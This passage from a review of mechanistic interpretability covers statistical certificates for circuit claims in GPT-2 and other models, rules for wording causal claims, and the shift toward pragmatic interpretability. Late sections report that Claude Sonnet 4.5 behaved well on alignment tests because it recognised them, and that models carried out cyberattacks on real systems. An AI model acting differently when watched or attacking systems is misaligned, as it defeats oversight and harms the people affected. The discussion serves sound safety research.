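$$D^* = \mu_S\log\frac{\mu_S}{\tau} + (1-\mu_S)\log\frac{1-\mu_S}{1-\tau}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, this gives:

| True success rate | $D^*$ per trial | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.0102 | 293 |
| 92% | 0.00237 | 1,260 |
| 91% | 0.000573 | 5,230 |
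| 90.5% | 0.000141 | 21,200 |
| 90.1% | 0.00000557 | 538,000 |

Halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. For a small gap $\Delta$, the distance is approximately $\Delta^2 / (2\tau(1-\tau))$, so the number of trials grows with $1/\Delta^2$. Increasing certainty by lowering $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the minimum number of trials by only 54%, because it depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$.

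### Small changes that cross a threshold

He et al. define circuit size, $M_\tau$, as the number of components in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds $\tau$. Suppose the best pair of heads in a model succeeds 90.1% of the time, no other pair or single head reaches 90%, and some set of three does much better. The circuit size at $\tau = 0.9$ is then 2. If a little more training lowers the pair's rate to 89.9%, the size jumps to 3, although the model has barely changed.

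Just before the jump, the circuit size is a whole head below 3, but confirming that it is less than 3 takes an average of at least 538,000 trials, because it requires confirming that the pair's rate exceeds 90%. In one GPT-2 model, the best pair's success rate crossed a similar threshold twice in the second half of training. At five successive checkpoints, the rate was 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3%, so the circuit size at $\tau = 0.95$ went from 2 to 3 and back to 2. The model's accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

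The same thing happens with any quantity calculated by selecting an item by one number and reporting another. To calculate circuit size, researchers select sets of heads by their success rate and report how many heads they contain. Another example is integrated information, which one theory of consciousness uses to measure how much a system is more than the sum of its parts. To calculate it, researchers compare every way of cutting the system's connections, select the cut that loses the least information per connection, and report that cut's total loss. In one four-unit network, a cut through 3 connections loses 0.267 bits and a cut through 10 loses 0.889 bits. Both lose 0.089 bits per connection, so a tiny change to the network can switch which cut is selected and more than triple the reported value.

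He and colleagues prove that near any smooth boundary of this kind,

$$D^*(\theta) \approx \frac{g(\theta)^2}{2V^*},$$

where $g$ is the gap between the two numbers that compete for selection, and $V^*$ depends on how informative the available actions are. The margin $F(\theta) - c$ does not appear in the formula. In a test with 6,000 small networks, every true claim about integrated information held by at least 0.13 bits, yet the most expensive 1% of claims cost at least 880 times as much as the median claim.

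Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe a similar weakness in automated methods for finding circuits. These methods estimate the average effect of each connection from a sample of prompts and keep the connections with the largest effects, so small fluctuations in the estimates can produce very different circuits. The researchers observed this in GPT-2 small and two Llama models when they drew new samples or changed the method's settings. They see this instability as a symptom of non-identifiability, but the two problems can occur separately. A large enough sample will settle the question if $D^*$ is small but positive, but no sample will if $D^*$ is zero.

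Selecting the best of many candidates makes false claims more likely, because the set with the highest score often did well on the sample by chance. He and colleagues simulated the common practice of testing every candidate on the same prompts and accepting the claim if any of them exceeds the threshold. When the best set's true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their certificates never accepted the false claim in the language models.

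### Equal accuracy, different circuits

To see how much circuit size varies among networks that perform equally well, He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each. The networks read a sequence of zeros and ones and output whether the number of ones so far is odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but at $\tau = 0.9$ the circuit size was 2 units in ten networks, 3 in nineteen and 4 in one.

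They then compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models that have the same architecture. The five shared a training recipe and differed only in the random seed. For each of the six models, they took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets of those heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested every pair of the 144 heads, in case the shortlist had missed a smaller circuit.

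| Model | Best pair | Best set of three | Circuit size at $\tau = 0.9$ | Median trials to certify that a set of this size suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 656 |

Two heads suffice in all five seed models, but certifying this takes over 180 times as many trials for seed 343 as for seed 81. The difference comes almost entirely from how far the best pair is above the threshold.

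Three heads can be enough in GPT-2 small, even though the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the same task has 26, because He and colleagues leave the rest of the model running. The chosen heads only have to carry the difference between two nearly identical prompts. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuit, so it had to perform the whole task. All three heads belong to the class that, according to Wang and colleagues, steers attention away from the repeated name.

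### Claims registered in advance

For larger models, nobody can tabulate every outcome beforehand, so He and colleagues tested their method using new prompts for each trial. They used seven models from three families, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were the names task, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions.

For each model and task, they first searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot study. They then registered claims of the form "some set of at most $k$ heads succeeds more than $\tau$ of the time", for seven values of $\tau$ from 50% to 98%, along with the predicted number of trials. After registering the claims, they ran the trials that counted toward the certificate.

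Of the 223 claims tested, 220 were certified, each after between 32 and 45,329 trials. On a separate sample of prompts, every certified set again exceeded its threshold. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of trials fell within a predicted range that was meant to cover 80%, so a pilot study can give a good idea of how many trials will be needed.

All three failures were claims at $\tau = 0.98$ in the smallest model. The most-tested sets succeeded between 98.04% and 98.10% of the time, and each claim used its full budget of 200,000 trials. Certifying a set with a true success rate of 98.04% would take at least 730,000 trials on average. The claims may well be true, but the success rates were too close to the threshold to certify them within this budget.

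He and colleagues registered a claim only if its best set had exceeded the threshold by more than 0.2 percentage points in the pilot study, so they expected nearly all of the claims to hold. The high proportion of certified claims therefore doesn't mean that most claims about circuits are true. It does show that the method works at this scale and can confirm good claims with a predictable number of interventions.

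The same method also confirmed that, in five of the models, refusing harmful requests depends on a single direction in the activations.

### Finding one set or ruling out all others

"Some set of at most $k$ heads suffices" is an existential claim, and one good set is enough to prove it. "No smaller set suffices" is a universal claim, which covers every smaller set. If each trial tests one set, the information distances are

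$$D^*_{\text{some}} = \max_S\, d_S, \qquad D^*_{\text{none}} = \frac{1}{\sum_S 1/d_S},$$

where $d_S$ is the distance for the set $S$ alone, counted as zero in the first formula if its rate does not exceed $\tau$. For the existential claim, the experimenter can spend every trial on the best set. For the universal claim, a single untested set could be the one that makes it false, so the experimenter has to test them all, and the minimum cost is the sum of the costs for the individual sets.

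The number of trials needed to certify an existential claim hardly depends on the number of possible sets, which reached $10^{26}$ for some of the registered claims. He and colleagues give each candidate a share of the allowed error when the search proposes it and count only trials run after that point, so the number of trials depends on how early the search proposes a good set. Combining the evidence in the wrong way can lose this advantage. In the GPT-2 models, a certificate that multiplied the evidence from all candidates needed 5 to 143 times as many trials as one that averaged it, because multiplying also adds a penalty for estimating the rates of the bad candidates.

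For the names task in a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, He et al. needed 100 trials to certify that some set of six heads suffices at $\tau = 0.9$, but 331,200 to certify that no pair does. They ran two trials for each of the model's 165,600 pairs of heads, which was enough because a set that succeeded 90% of the time would fail both trials only 1% of the time.

The experimenter can dismiss many pairs on the basis of two prompts each without raising the probability of wrongly accepting the universal claim above 5%. If the claim is false, at least one particular pair reaches the threshold, and the experimenter can accept the claim only by dismissing that pair too. The 5% limit applies to that pair however many others there are.

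The results leave this model's circuit size somewhere between 3 and 6. One could find out whether three heads suffice by trying to rule out all 31.7 million sets of three, but at two trials per set, this would take more than 63 million trials. He and colleagues certified all 118 of the universal claims they tested, but they did not test sets larger than pairs. They could determine the exact circuit size for 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling capitals, the circuit size was 2 heads in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 3 in both the next smaller and the next larger model, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

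### Certifying the score of a given explanation

In July 2026, Asiaee introduced certified interventional fidelity, a method for certifying how well an existing explanation predicts the effects of interventions. The researcher chooses how to draw inputs and interventions, and how to score each trial from 0 to 1. The method is used to certify the expected score over inputs and interventions drawn this way. If the explanation is a simplified model of the network, for example, a trial could score 1 when the model and the network give the same output after matching interventions, and 0 otherwise.

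Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the results look good. But an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the sample size was chosen in advance. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every trial. With 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time.

One way to construct such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a proposed average $m$. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and after $n$ trials with scores $Y_1, \ldots, Y_n$ has

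$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t - m)\big),$$

where the gambler chooses each bet $\lambda_t$ before seeing $Y_t$. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the probability that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The interval therefore excludes any $m$ against which the gambler has made that much. When the scores vary little, this takes far fewer trials than a simpler method that uses only their range. In Asiaee's experiments, the saving was usually between 10 and 30 times.

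Asiaee scored circuits in GPT-2 small by their recovery under activation patching on the names task. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% on average, and 357 trials were enough to certify a recovery of at least 95%. A circuit of three heads was also certified at that level, after 840 trials. Both certificates are valid, but they don't help anyone decide which circuit is the better explanation.

The score also depends on which interventions the researcher chooses. Asiaee simplified a network that classifies handwritten digits by reducing one of its layers from 512 units to 256. In each trial, every remaining unit had some probability of taking the value it had for another image. When that probability was 10%, one simplified network agreed with the original 98.4% of the time. When it was 50%, agreement fell to 55.9%. Both figures are correct, but they measure agreement under different interventions.

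If certain interventions seem likely to expose failures, the researcher can try them more often and give each of these trials less weight, so that the average still estimates the score over the original mix of interventions. In one comparison, this took more trials than random sampling. A sampler that learned from past failures needed a median of 118 trials to show that a poor explanation scored below 70%, compared with 88 for random sampling. It needed about three times as many trials as random sampling to certify a good explanation.

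Other methods offer different guarantees. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that the discovered circuit would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset. This addresses instability, but it doesn't establish whether a different circuit would work equally well. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in image classifiers and proves, instead of testing on samples, that they agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs or for a whole range of patched values.

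### Why the impossibility results still hold

He and colleagues could certify so many claims, even though networks have many incompatible explanations, because the certified claims are weaker than full explanations. A success rate is an average of the results of interventions that the experimenter can perform. Two mechanisms that give the same results for all of those interventions have the same success rate, so the rate is identifiable by construction. It is uncertain only because the number of trials is limited.

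He and colleagues' prompts alone don't show what the heads compute. On these prompts, the two rules for the names task, one based on repetition and the other on grammatical role, still predict the same successes. $D^*$ is therefore zero for the claim that the heads track repetition, unless the experimenter adds other prompts or interventions.

Misleading successes would also pass certification, such as the names algorithm's perfect score on an untrained Pythia model, or a swap that works through a dormant pathway. Asiaee therefore describes certified fidelity as solving the problem of estimation, not identification.

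Existential claims also don't establish uniqueness, since "some set of three heads suffices" is still true if a hundred sets do. The exhaustive tests of the GPT-2 models showed that exactly one pair passed at $\tau = 0.9$ in each seed model, but this uniqueness was shown for only one kind of intervention. In GPT-2 small, He and colleagues found three heads that steer attention, while the three heads in Asiaee's smallest circuit copy names to the output. The two sets share no heads, yet each passed its own test.

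A certificate also applies only to the prompts the experimenter samples from. He and colleagues used twelve sentence templates for the names task. If all twelve were equally common, a set of heads that always succeeded on eleven and always failed on the twelfth would have a success rate of 91.7%. It could then be certified at 90%, and further trials would only confirm the average.

Such differences between templates are a realistic concern. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections across groups, so random variation between prompts is unlikely to explain the difference. The two groups may still use the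 same algorithm, since Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections can work in the same way. But a success rate measured on one group would be a poor guide to the effect of swapping the same components on the other.

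## How claims about mechanisms should be stated

He and colleagues could certify a claim about attention heads only after writing down the prompts, the intervention and the threshold. Most interpretability papers word their findings more loosely. They say that some heads "are the circuit" for a task, or that a model "encodes" a concept, but do not state which experiment could have proved them wrong. Two position papers from 2026 propose stricter wording, and both examine how published papers word their claims.

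### Quantity, interventions and alternatives

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state an estimand, an intervention class and the remaining equivalence class for every claim. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the researchers' question if they could compute it exactly. The intervention class is the set of manipulations needed to estimate it.

Naming the estimand matters because the same phrase can describe several quantities. Wang and colleagues, who found 26 heads, and He and colleagues, who found three, could both have called theirs "the heads that perform the task". But the two experiments measured different quantities, so neither result refutes the other.

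A claim can go beyond its evidence because it belongs to a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy than the evidence. For example, a researcher might infer that a model uses some information because a classifier can read it from the activations. A claim can also go too far when the evidence is at the right level but fits several explanations. The researcher then needs further interventions, or an assumption that rules out the alternatives.

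### What a successful patch supports

Suppose a researcher patches one head in the names task, replacing its output with the one from a prompt where the names are swapped, and the model's answer moves towards the other name. According to Joshi and colleagues, the researcher may say that intervening on this head changes the answer on the tested prompts, but not that the result holds for all prompts of this kind, or that the head is the mechanism, since other heads might have the same effect.

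Patching and ablation also test different properties, as the four rules for $h_1$ and $h_2$ show. Patching tests whether $h_1$ is sufficient, meaning that patching it from a run on $x = 1$ into a run on $x = 0$ changes the output to 1. Ablation tests whether $h_1$ is necessary, meaning that setting it to 0 at $x = 1$ changes the output to 0.

| Rule for the output | Is $h_1$ sufficient? | Is $h_1$ necessary? |
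|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | Yes | Yes |
| $h_1$ OR $h_2$ | Yes | No |
| $h_1$ AND $h_2$ | No | Yes |
| $h_2$ | No | No |

Researchers cannot tell the rule $h_1$ from OR by patching alone, or from AND by ablating alone. Joshi and colleagues endorse earlier advice to test in both directions, which is enough to identify the rule in this example.

Necessity can be treated as a counterfactual claim, because it concerns what would have happened on a particular input. On that view, it requires a model of what stays fixed. Rerunning the prompt without the component meets most of this requirement in a network, but the word "necessary" still leaves some choices unstated. In GPT-2 small, the heads that normally copy a name from the prompt look less important when the backup heads can take over than when the experimenter holds the backups at their usual activity. "Necessary" can also mean that nothing else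 in the network could have produced the behaviour, which one ablation can't establish.

The difference between "a circuit" and "the circuit" is a difference between existence and uniqueness. If $S$ is a set of components that passes the test, then

$$\text{shown: } \exists\, S, \qquad \text{implied by "the": } \exists!\, S \text{ up to } \sim.$$

The symbol $\exists!$ means "there is exactly one", and $\sim$ stands for the differences one has agreed to ignore, such as idle connections. The researcher has to search for alternatives, because moving to a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy would not close this gap. In their five retrained copies of GPT-2 small, He and colleagues did this for pairs of heads, so they could fairly write "the only pair" for that intervention and threshold. Chen and colleagues found two circuits that barely overlap, and by their test neither is "the" circuit.

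Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction between controlling a behaviour and representing a concept. If adding a vector makes a model more polite, the vector can be used to control politeness. Claiming that the model represents politeness along that vector means claiming that the model's own computation uses this variable. Evidence for that would include the vector changing politeness in other kinds of text and affecting little else. Ideally, interventions on it would also combine in the expected way with interventions on other parts of the computation.

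### How published papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models to see how often a claim's wording goes beyond its method. They rated the method and the wording separately on Pearl's hierarchy. For methods, they counted probing as association, and patching, ablation and steering as intervention. For wording, they counted "predicts" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. They defined the gap as the number of levels by which the wording exceeds the method.

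| Gap | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| One level | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two levels | 23 | 12.4% |

One claim rested on conceptual analysis and got no score. Overall, 53.5% of the claims had a gap (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, which suggests that lack of space is not the reason for the gaps. The average rate was 64% for papers that search for circuits and 35% for applied papers.

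The main annotator was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5. Humans defined the levels and reviewed the worked examples. In a check of 43 claims against the original papers, 84% needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified all the claims using the same written instructions. Joshi and colleagues measured the models' agreement with Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.66 for the method's level and 0.56 for both the wording's level and the gap. The researchers had set a standard of 0.6 for both levels in advance, which the classification of wording did not meet. In 47.8% of cases, all seven models agreed on whether there was a gap.

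The headline figure therefore depends on the reader. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 found 41.9% when it worked from the fixed instructions, compared with 53.5% in the original annotation. Joshi and colleagues also calculate that the original figure falls to 47.0% if one does not count the gap in the 12 claims where it comes only from a conventional verb or the word "the".

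The paper is also inconsistent in its wording. Its annotation instructions classify "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but its checklist for authors requires only associational evidence for "X encodes Y". A probing paper that uses the word therefore has the largest possible gap between claim and evidence under the instructions, and no gap under the checklist. Interchange interventions likewise count as interventional in one place and counterfactual in the other. Choosing verbs more carefully will not be enough if even the scale's designers can put the same verb at both ends of it, so it is safer to describe the experiment.

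The study measures how readers might misunderstand a claim. It doesn't measure how often findings are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using it that way. One paper with strong wording, for example, described an algorithm that several groups had independently confirmed. A hedge such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's level, but annotators noted an explicit hedge in only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap.

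### Disclosing the assumptions

A precisely worded result still needs assumptions before it supports a mechanism. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, object that papers often report a good score in place of those assumptions. They give examples for the common methods:

| Method | What papers report | What the causal claim also assumes |
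|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Effect of the patch | The effect does not run through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Distributed alignment search | Accuracy of the alignment | The search found a real correspondence and did not create one |
| Steering with sparse autoencoder features | Change in behaviour | The features are the model's own units and do not split further |
| Probing followed by ablation | Effect of the ablation | The concept is in one place and the ablation removes all of it |

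The toy network with a dormant unit and the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models showed that the first two assumptions can fail. For the third, Lin and Liu cite a 2025 experiment in which Leask and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same data. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, so the list of features depends partly on the size the researcher chooses.

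Their remedy is a norm with five parts:

1. The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. The main text has a numbered section of identification assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the paper tests it, shows how the conclusion changes if it fails, or says what finding would count against it.
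5. The paper discusses how its conclusions change if the key assumptions are false.

Claims about mechanisms should follow the practice in econometrics, where a paper on a policy's effect normally opens with the assumptions used to separate that effect from other influences. Economists still argue about causes, but because the assumptions are stated, they can argue about those directly. Lin and Liu let the researcher choose the causal framework.

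Disclosure is a limited remedy. A paper can state in one sentence that a network stores a variable linearly, and readers may still have no way to check. The fourth part of the norm helps most, because it requires authors to state what would count against the assumption. Lin and Liu recognise that the new section could become boilerplate and want reviewers to guard against this. They answer the objection that interpretability is engineering by saying that the requirement doesn't apply to papers that avoid causal language.

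Lin and Liu audited ten papers from four areas of the field. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. None tested an assumption in a way that could have falsified it, and three offered a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so in part. The two that kept scores and assumptions apart were mainly critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the pattern is in the field.

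In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers and again credited none with a section on identification assumptions. Lin and Liu call this result robust, but the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, area, venue and year. Without the main text, they would probably have found no such sections whatever the papers contained. The evidence that these sections are missing therefore comes almost entirely from the ten papers in the first audit. The second audit can show only what readers learn from an abstract.

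The coders also disagreed often. Cohen's $\kappa$, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement, was 0.56 for the type of claim, 0.52 for whether the paper tested an assumption, 0.43 for treating scores as causal support, and only 0.26 for whether the paper disclosed its assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers treated a score as causal support, depending on how one resolves the disagreements. Lin and Liu read the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that "partial discussion" is an unclear category.

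They also apply the norm to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, and argue that Wang and colleagues never dealt with the possibility that an intervention activates parallel circuits. This seems too harsh, because Wang and colleagues discovered and named the backup heads that take over after an ablation. They did not list the assumption that such pathways are absent, but readers could learn from their paper that this assumption is false.

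### Rewriting a claim about heads

The two proposals are compatible. To see what they would change, suppose a paper says, "These heads are the circuit for indirect-object identification," referring to the three heads that He and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

The task's name should be replaced first, because it covers far more sentences than anyone tested. A better version is "In GPT-2 small, these three heads are the circuit for choosing between two names in sentences from our twelve templates." This version also no longer covers other models, which is appropriate because two heads were enough in all five retrained copies.

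The phrase "are the circuit for" should be replaced with a description of the experiment: "Replacing these heads' outputs at the last token with their outputs on a prompt that repeats the other name usually makes the model switch to that prompt's answer." This wording removes the claim that the circuit is unique and the suggestion that the three heads could do the whole task alone, which the experiment never tested.

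A claim that uses "usually" should state a minimum rate, and the choice of rate affects how many trials are needed. The three heads succeed on about 90.5% of prompt pairs, so showing that their success rate is above 90% at the 5% significance level takes at least 21,200 trials on average. Showing that it is above 85% takes about 224. The lower threshold would serve most purposes equally well, but the researcher should choose it before seeing the results.

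With the remaining alternatives added, the claim becomes:

> We drew pairs of prompts from twelve templates. The two prompts in each pair differ only in which name occurs twice. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of these three heads at the last token with their outputs on the other prompt makes the model rank the other prompt's answer above the original answer in more than 90% of pairs. If this claim were false, our procedure would have had at most a 5% chance of accepting it. We have not ruled out that other sets of heads work equally well, that the heads respond to grammatical role instead of repetition, that the effect runs through a pathway the model does not normally use, or that the replacement always fails on one of the templates.

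A claim that lists the alternative explanations is too long for most abstracts, but "Swapping the outputs of three heads switches GPT-2 small's answer on over 90% of our prompt pairs" is short and accurate. The list can go in the main text, where readers can also use it to decide which prompts and interventions to try next.

### Rewriting a claim about steering

When a researcher uses a steering vector like those of Venkatesh and Kurapath to claim that "the model represents formality along this direction", the label "formality" goes beyond the evidence. If the formal prompts used to find the vector were also more polite than the casual ones, "politeness" would fit the data just as well. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that a label describes a direction together with the contrast used to find it, and that researchers should check the label against other contrasts.

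The next step is to state the vector's effect relative to no steering: "Adding this vector makes the model's text more formal than its unsteered text on more than 80% of new prompts." With a vector that has no effect, the steered text would be the more formal one about half the time. If the true share is 90%, certifying the claim at the 5% level takes at least 82 prompts on average. A random vector of the same length provides a second comparison, since almost any disturbance might change a text's style.

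Venkatesh and Kurapath report no such comparison with unsteered text, so the numbers in the full version are invented:

> Adding this vector at layer 15 makes the model's text more formal than its unsteered text on more than 80% of prompts from our list, as rated by a judge who does not know which text was steered. If this claim were false, our procedure would have had at most a 5% chance of accepting it. A random vector of the same length made the text more formal on 52% of prompts. We have not ruled out that other vectors have the same effect, that this one also changes the text's politeness or length, or that it fails on other kinds of prompt. We have not tested whether the model uses this direction when nobody steers it.

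How much the remaining alternatives matter depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a simple classifier requires identifying the activations only up to an invertible linear change of coordinates, and that steering requires identifying only the subspace that holds the concept. Editing a particular piece of knowledge may require identifying individual coordinates. Someone who only wants the model to write formal emails could reasonably stop at the statement above.

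### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers would go further and judge all interpretability work by how useful it is. In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain the decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and advise researchers to measure progress on proxy tasks. These are objective tests chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards the final goal, which for them is the safe development of advanced AI.

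Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests dropped unexpectedly to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. The team showed that the tests had stopped working without needing a complete account of the model.

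Nanda and colleagues also draw on their own disappointing results. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct the activations. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given error meant for understanding the model. The researchers had expected classifiers built on these features to generalise better to unfamiliar data. They learned that this was mostly not the case by testing the classifiers, which they could not have learned from the reconstruction scores. They don't claim that complete reverse-engineering is impossible or that others should stop trying.

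Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of models' mechanisms, and now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Another is that models have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real systems, and the team has to find out why.

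Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite knowledge edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and steering vectors and probes that fail on unfamiliar data. Each method was useful on the original test, but its success there did not show where it would stop working.

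The Sonnet 4.5 example shows why this matters even to a pragmatist. Subtracting the vector may have made the model less aware of the test, so that it behaved as it would in ordinary use, or it may have disturbed the model in some other way and caused misbehaviour that ordinary users would never see. The 8% estimates hidden misalignment only if the first explanation is right. Comparisons with random vectors, or with vectors for unrelated concepts, help to decide between the two explanations. A researcher who runs these comparisons is testing identification, even if the paper doesn't use the word.

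The reply is less convincing where Joshi and colleagues say that identifiability makes such failures predictable. Their examples are failures that had already happened, and they list as an open question whether formal criteria could predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will carry over to. Guarantees of identifiability also depend on conditions that may not hold. For example, a method they recommend can recover concepts such as sentiment and topic from pairs of texts, but can't separate the two if they always change together in the data.

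Like any other experiment, a proxy task can shrink the equivalence class. Nanda and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar data shrank it more than the reconstruction scores did. The two sides therefore disagree less about method than it seems, and whether alternatives have to be excluded depends on the claim. A monitor that flags bad behaviour needs to be reliable on the cases it will meet, whatever the mechanism, though someone still has to find out which cases those are. Investigating why a model attacked a real system means identifying one cause among several possible ones, so the others have to be excluded. Such investigations are now part of Lindsey's near-term work.

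### A proposed logic of inference

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) proposes how to choose the next experiment, which the wording rules and the disclosure norm leave open. The proposal is based largely on the history of neuroscience. It starts from the premise that every result depends partly on how it is measured, then sets out five questions. Is the mechanism in single neurons, in features, in circuits or in the activity of a whole population? Does the network use the information it contains? What does each component do? How do the components depend on one another? What stays the same across conditions or in other networks?

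The third question is whether the evidence establishes a component's causal role or only its causal relevance. If ablating a component changes the behaviour, the component is relevant, but several accounts of what it does may still fit the result. In zebra finches, for example, suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts singing at once, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden intervention disturbed other areas that depend on the region, so its effect did not reveal what the region itself contributes.

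Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to state the operation they think a component performs and to predict from it where an intervention should have an effect and where it should not. If the three heads in GPT-2 small steer attention away from the repeated name, patching them should change where the name-copying heads attend, but the earlier heads that detect the repetition should not change. Showing only that the answer changes would not be enough.

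An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth question. Before a planned movement, neurons on both sides of a region of the motor cortex show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the end of the delay. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and restore the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown. A comparable experiment in a neural network ablates two components separately and then together, as Chen and colleagues did with the connections they found in GPT-2.

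The order of the questions is not fixed, and a late result can overturn an early choice. For example, if a circuit's algorithm stays the same across models while its heads change, the algorithm may be the better thing to explain. This makes the proposal more flexible than a checklist but less strict. Despite the title, it has no formal rules for deciding when the evidence is sufficient. A researcher who follows it would still need something like He and colleagues' certificates to decide when to stop testing, and a list of candidate mechanisms to know what the tests have excluded.
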